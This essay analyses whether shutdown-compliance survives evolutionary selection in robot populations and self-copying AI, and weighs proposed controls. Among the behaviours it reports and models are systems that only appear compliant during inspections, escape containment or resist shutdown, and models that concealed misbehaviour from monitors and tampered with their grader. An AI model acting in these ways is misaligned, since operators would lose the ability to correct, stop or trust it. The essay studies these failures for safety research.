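*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside an AI agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. This resembles keeping a robot's stop routine outside its genome. The paper also recommends milder options, such as slowing or pausing an agent, so that operators are not limited to full operation or full shutdown.

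A system that can describe shutdown is more like the planning robot discussed earlier than an evolved robot or the warehouse robot, because it can respond to what a button means without having experienced the button's effects. Its resistance to shutdown would count as avoidance, in the sense used for robots, only if its training had rewarded it for evading interruption.

An experimenter could test for this difference by erasing what each robot had learned from past interruptions. The Sarsa robot would start trying outdoor work again and stay indoors only after the operator interrupted enough new trips. The robot dog might still resist, because its language model could read the label on the button.

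## Does corrigibility survive selection over a population?

An engineer can build a robot that always stops on command, but its descendants may not always do so. In an evolving population, robots can differ in this trait, mutation can destroy it, and selection can make it more or less common.

Suppose each robot's genome contains a response to a radio stop signal, and mutation breaks the response in 1 in 1,000 copies. If stopping has no effect on how many copies a genome leaves, about half the robots will have lost the response after 693 generations. At 70 seconds per generation, as in the e-puck experiments, that takes about 13.5 hours. If robots that obey the signal leave 2% fewer copies, selection speeds up the loss, and robots that ignore the signal go from 1% to 50% of the population in under 4.5 hours. An operator can also use selection to preserve the response. If robots that fail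 regular tests leave 10% fewer copies, and obeying doesn't reduce copying, the share of robots that fail settles at about 1%, where selection removes them as fast as mutation creates them.

Keeping the stop routine outside the genome would prevent this loss, but robots could still evolve to stay out of range.

A population can also become harder to correct without any new mutation. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) proves that selection can push the average rate of forbidden copying in a population of self-copying software agents above a safety limit, even though no agent's own rate changes. The same arithmetic applies to robots that miss stop signals. If 95% of robots miss 1% of signals and the other 5% miss 10%, the average robot misses 1.45%. If the less reliable robots leave more copies and grow to half the population, the average rises to 5.5%. A laboratory that approved the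 original population under a 2% limit would have to test it again.

### Breeder and ecosystem settings

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry focus on this problem in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. They argue that AI systems may soon evolve in the full Darwinian sense, and that the danger depends on who controls reproduction. In a breeder setting, people set the selection criteria and decide what reproduces, whereas in an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, selfish replication in ecosystem settings reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

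Some robot experiments are breeder settings, and others are closer to ecosystem settings. When Floreano and colleagues bred predator and prey robots, a computer chose the parents by a score that people had written, which makes it a breeder setting. Under mEDEA, nobody chooses the parents, but the robots still drive in a pen that someone can switch off, so this is an ecosystem setting only in a limited sense.

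Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not think breeding is safe either. Selecting cows for milk or sheep for wool does not change how easy it is to control their reproduction, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape control. A system might not need great intelligence to do this. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain. AI might also evolve faster than organisms do. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could predict what it needs in order to replicate, then find and add the code, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other bacteria. The small controllers in today's robot collectives have to wait for a useful mutation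 to occur by chance.

### Does imperfect containment select for escape?

The paper's boldest claim is that any attempt to control evolving AI "will select for the capability to circumvent the control" unless it is completely effective. Boudry quotes this passage in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and largely accepts it for AI that reproduces in the wild. The standard example is bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. But as a general rule, the claim leaves out conditions that matter a great deal to someone supervising robots.

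Selection can favor escape only if the trait that saved the survivors is heritable. Suppose a stop signal reaches 95 out of 100 robots, and only the other five reproduce. If those five missed the signal because of random radio interference, their descendants will be no better at missing the next one. If they missed it because they have a heritable tendency to shelter behind a metal cabinet, their descendants will tend to shelter there too, and the next signal will probably reach a smaller share of them.

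Escape also spreads only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. When the operator removes only one robot in a hundred, avoiders gain about 0.5% in the two-type model, and a mutation that let a robot meet 5% more neighbours would spread about ten times as fast. Contrary to the institute's statement, then, imperfect control does not always select most strongly for escape. Antibiotics do select most strongly for resistance, because they kill almost every bacterium that lacks it.

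Timing matters as well, since late removals and complete stops do not favour avoiders, however imperfect the containment is in other ways.

A model from November 2026 shows how the severity of control matters. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider people who judge AI systems and restrict the copying of those that seem to serve only themselves. The penalty *π* is the share of copies that a system loses if it fails the judgement, and *ε* is the probability that the judgement is wrong. Systems can respond in four ways, each with its own growth factor, leaving out a factor common to all:

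- Self-directed systems make no concessions: 1 − (1 − *ε*)*π*
- Compliant systems really help people, at a cost *c*: (1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*)
- Display systems pay a cost *c*ᴅ to look compliant: 1 − *c*ᴅ
- Escape systems pay a cost *c*ᴇ to copy themselves where people have no control: 1 − *c*ᴇ

In a robot collective, a compliant robot might stay within the operator's reach, a display robot might do so only during inspections, and an escape robot might copy its genome behind the cupboard. Lo and Zhao work through an example in which compliance costs 10%, display 15% and escape 20%, and one judgement in ten is wrong:

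| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Selection favours compliance only when the penalty lies between about 12% and 56%. The lower limit is *c* / (1 − 2*ε* + *cε*), because a weaker penalty harms a self-directed system less than compliance would. The upper limit is (*c*ᴅ − *c*) / (*ε*(1 − *c*)), with *c*ᴇ replacing *c*ᴅ if escape is less burdensome than display. Above this limit, mistaken judgements harm compliant systems so much that systems do better by only looking compliant.

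Better judgement would therefore help more than harsher punishment. With the same fitness losses from compliance and display, but only one wrong judgement in 20, selection would favour compliance even if every system that failed lost all its copies. But if display reduced fitness by 8%, less than compliance does, no penalty could make selection favour compliance. An operator could increase the loss from display by inspecting robots at unpredictable times, which would force them to behave well more often.

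Imperfect containment can thus favour robots that cooperate, robots that pretend to, or robots that escape. Lo and Zhao present their results as theoretical conditions and warn that the quantities are hard to estimate. Nobody has measured how much compliance or display would reduce a real robot's fitness.

### The domestication argument

The dispute over evolving AI goes back to 2023, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would favour selfish systems. He reasoned that companies adopt whatever helps them beat their rivals, so a company that holds back for safety loses ground. On this argument, systems that deceive people, gain influence and resist shutdown could spread even if nobody wanted those traits.

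The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI is being domesticated. In their abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, they accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that the process becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it, and that people can select for docility and obedience. They doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfishness under these conditions. They agree with Hendrycks that AI could gravely endanger people if it went feral and reproduced without supervision.

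*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that AI tends to become submissive and flattering, not domineering, because developers select it for being useful. It warns that a flattering system will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that control over AI is not centralised. Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs without a common plan, and their differing preferences made it less likely that every breed would develop in the same direction. If criminals select AI for its ability to attack computers, Boudry blames the criminals rather than blind evolution.

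However, people do not always select for the trait they want. Suppose a workshop manager keeps the robots that ask for help least often and replaces the rest. The manager wants reliable robots, but this rule also favours robots that fail to report their faults. The population becomes harder to correct even though this is a breeder setting, where a human makes every choice.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a similar problem, in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. If fooling human evaluators adds to the reproductive success a system gets from its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. For robots, that could mean counting the boxes they deliver. The count would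 have to come from something the robots cannot tamper with, or they might evolve to exploit it, like the programs that passed their tests by deleting the answers.

### Can developers see what they are selecting?

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary for the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July, in *Reply to Boudry*, that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that usefulness trades off against control. A robot that asks permission before every move is easy to control but gets little done, so its owner has a reason to loosen the rules.

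If a controller fails dangerously in one situation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 random situations has about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 situations. Yet 1,000 robots running that controller, each facing one new situation a minute, would meet 100,000 situations in 100 minutes.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that dog breeders also selected on visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genes or development. This is a fair answer to the idea that breeders must understand the internal workings of what they breed. It is less convincing for rare failures, because a dog with a dangerous flaw is one animal, while a laboratory can load the same flawed controller into every robot it owns.

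Boudry also argues that developers already select against deception by retraining language models that behave deceptively. Newer models also score better on tests of alignment, or how well their behaviour fits what people want. Selection against deception works only if the tests reveal it. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. A good score under such conditions would be weak evidence that a model was safe to copy.

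Boudry regards much of this behaviour as only apparent deception. A language model learns from text by people who sometimes deceive, and once it is in use, its future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. Defining avoidance by a behaviour's history helps to separate the cases without assuming that the model wants anything. By this definition, a model that conceals misbehaviour because concealment escaped penalties during training is avoiding correction, at least within that training, but a model that deceives because it is continuing a story about a deceiver is not.

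The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI into the wild and agrees that such AI would be hard to eradicate. Müller and colleagues concede that the self-copying AI systems reported so far did not evolve this ability. The two sides disagree about how near the danger is and how bad it would be. Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that excessive caution also does harm, as it did with nuclear power. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

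The domestication argument applies to robots only to the extent that people control their copying, so it hardly applies to mEDEA. Bredeche and colleagues recommend restricting embodied evolution as little as possible, but doing so would give up the control that Boudry's reassurance depends on.

### Moving reproduction to one place

The best-known proposal for keeping evolving robots in a breeder setting is a reproduction centre. Eiben and colleagues describe robots that evolve both their bodies and their controllers, and that could reproduce only at a central facility with 3D printers and assembly arms. Staff could count the robots, limit how many the centre built each day and test each one before release. A kill switch would shut down production and so halt evolution.

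The drawbacks of a single reproduction centre are greatest where evolving robots would be most useful. A centre on Earth cannot quickly build robots suited to conditions on another planet, and one outside a mine has to wait for data from inside. The kill switch also leaves existing robots running, so the operator still needs a way to stop them. Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely, though conceivable, that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the centre. As a further barrier, they suggest controlling the supply of an ingredient that every new robot needs.

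A centre that controls bodies does not stop robots from exchanging controllers by radio. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) recommends that developers sign AI variants and be able to revoke them. An engineer could adapt this idea by making each robot run only genomes with a valid digital signature from a central computer. Every mutated genome would then need that computer's approval, so robots out of contact would stop evolving. The signature would also prove only that the computer had approved the genome, which might still be unsafe.

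Even a small leak of unapproved genomes can matter if the approved population keeps growing. Suppose two unapproved genomes slip through each generation, and each leaves half a successor on average, so that every such line eventually dies out. The expected number of unapproved genomes levels off at four. But if the approved population doubles regularly and the leak grows with it, the number of unapproved genomes keeps growing too. Cadotte proves a general version of this result and concludes that developers must limit how fast a system produces unauthorised copies, as well as how long those copies last.

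*Embodied Artificial Evolution* proposes a freeze switch alongside a kill switch. The freeze switch would stop evolution once the robots had the properties people wanted, but let them keep working. Freezing a population prevents selection from producing new ways to avoid the operator. It also stops the robots from adapting to changes in their surroundings, and it preserves any fault that nobody noticed before the operator pressed the switch.

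Any of these systems can fail because staff may hesitate to stop a robot they like. A written rule for when to press the switch would make this less likely, but it would also cause some unnecessary shutdowns.

### Screening, value checks and recorders

Screening each new robot before release could catch lost stop routines and other obvious faults. Eiben and colleagues point out that staff could inspect a genome before building the robot, and destroy the genome if it failed a safety test. Inspection is easier for a behaviour tree than for a neural network.

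Testing every robot takes time and can miss rare faults. It also selects for the ability to pass the tests, as in Avida, so the screeners would need to vary the tests and sometimes repeat them on robots already at work.

Eiben and colleagues recommend checking that built-in values persist in each new robot, but this raises the same difficulty. It would require a way to combine fixed values with features that can change, which they describe as new technology. A value such as "do not reproduce independently" is also much harder to test than a response to a radio signal, because the robot may never get an opportunity to break it during the test.

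A different risk is that robots might evolve to stop sharing their data. To address this, every robot could carry a data recorder, like the flight recorder in an aircraft. A recorder outside the evolving controller could log the robot's movements, sensor readings and messages even if the controller stopped transmitting them. The hardware uses power and storage, and someone has to read the logs. If the operator has to catch a robot to get its recorder, they may never get data from the robots that most need checking. The recorder could instead send its data over a separate radio link, but a robot that stayed out of range would still escape notice.

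Eiben and colleagues also suggest simulations that forecast where evolution is heading, though they consider accurate forecasts beyond current reach.

### When does a system need these controls?

Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to enforce until regulators can measure it. They want assessors to ask whether an AI system contains a working evolutionary loop, and list five properties to look for. Robots running mEDEA have most of them:

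| Property | E-pucks running mEDEA |
|---|---|
| Creates new instances by itself | Yes, robots load genomes from one another |
| Passes on lasting changes | Yes, later genomes carry earlier mutations |
| Has a source of variation | Yes, through random mutation |
| Is under selection | Yes, genomes that reach more robots spread |
| Has access to a wider environment | Very little, in a closed pen |

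Twenty small robots in a pen are not a serious danger, so simply counting these properties would exaggerate the risk. How much access the robots have matters more here than how many of the properties they have. Rana and Singh propose firm limits for releasing powerful AI agents, such as not letting them acquire cloud computing independently or deploy themselves unsupervised, along with shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. But they do not say how much heritability or selection is too much. An assessment on the day of release could also miss later changes, such as someone connecting the robots to the internet months afterward.

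They would also require developers to keep lineage records, showing which versions of a system descend from which. For a robot collective, this would mean logging every genome, its parent and every intervention. An operator could then calculate whether robots that avoided intervention had left more copies than their neighbours, instead of guessing from how hard they were to catch. This would require a good deal of extra equipment and data, and the records would miss any genome exchange out of range of the logging system.

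### Changing what an intervention costs a genome

Other measures follow from the theory of selection and don't require testing a robot's values. They change how an intervention affects the number of copies a genome leaves, so that avoiding intervention no longer increases that number.

An operator can wait until a robot has finished copying before inspecting it, repairing it or updating its software. This is unsuitable for dangerous faults, because they can spread in the meantime. The operator could later use lineage records to find and delete the copies. But deleting copies that are still broadcasting is another early removal, which again favors robots that are hard to find.

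When handling has to happen earlier, the operator can save the robot's genome, its store of received genomes and the time left in its generation, then restore all three after the repair. If the robot missed a fifth of its broadcasts during the repair, the operator could give it the same number of extra broadcasts. The number has to be about right, because too few still favours robots that avoid handling, and too many favours robots that get themselves handled. This measure cannot solve the hardest case, where the genome itself is the fault and restoring it defeats the purpose of the intervention.

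For faults in the genome, the operator can stop the whole population and restart it from genomes saved before the fault appeared. A complete restart leaves no survivors to pass on an ability to escape, but a single missed robot can reintroduce the fault. The operator also loses the work the robots would have done during the stop and every useful adaptation since the last save. The saved genomes may contain the beginnings of the same fault, so the operator would need to test them first.

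Operators can also make cooperation advantageous to a genome. In another part of their model, Lo and Zhao suppose that a failure sometimes hits every member of an AI lineage at once, and that people restore only the members that have been helping them. If such failures occur with probability *p* per generation and helping reduces the number of copies a member makes by a share *c*, the lineage grows fastest when its members help in a share *p*/*c* of their actions. With failures in 5% of generations and a 10% reduction in copies, that share is one half. If failures fall to 1% of generations, it drops to one tenth, so selection favors less cooperation in more reliable machines.

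For robots, the equivalent would be to repair or recharge the ones that stay reachable first. Staff would have to judge carefully which robots those are, because restoring robots at random rewards the ones that never cooperate just as much. An organisation might stop doing this, because the work falls on the people who judge the robots while everyone nearby benefits. The incentive to stay reachable also disappears if the robots can recharge and repair themselves, or if there are too many for the available staff.

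Cooperation would not last long after the operator stopped rewarding it. If cooperative robots then make 5% fewer copies per generation than uncooperative ones, the ratio of cooperative to uncooperative robots falls by about 92% in 50 generations. Lo and Zhao calculate this figure for AI systems after human control ends. Fifty generations take just under an hour with e-puck robots.
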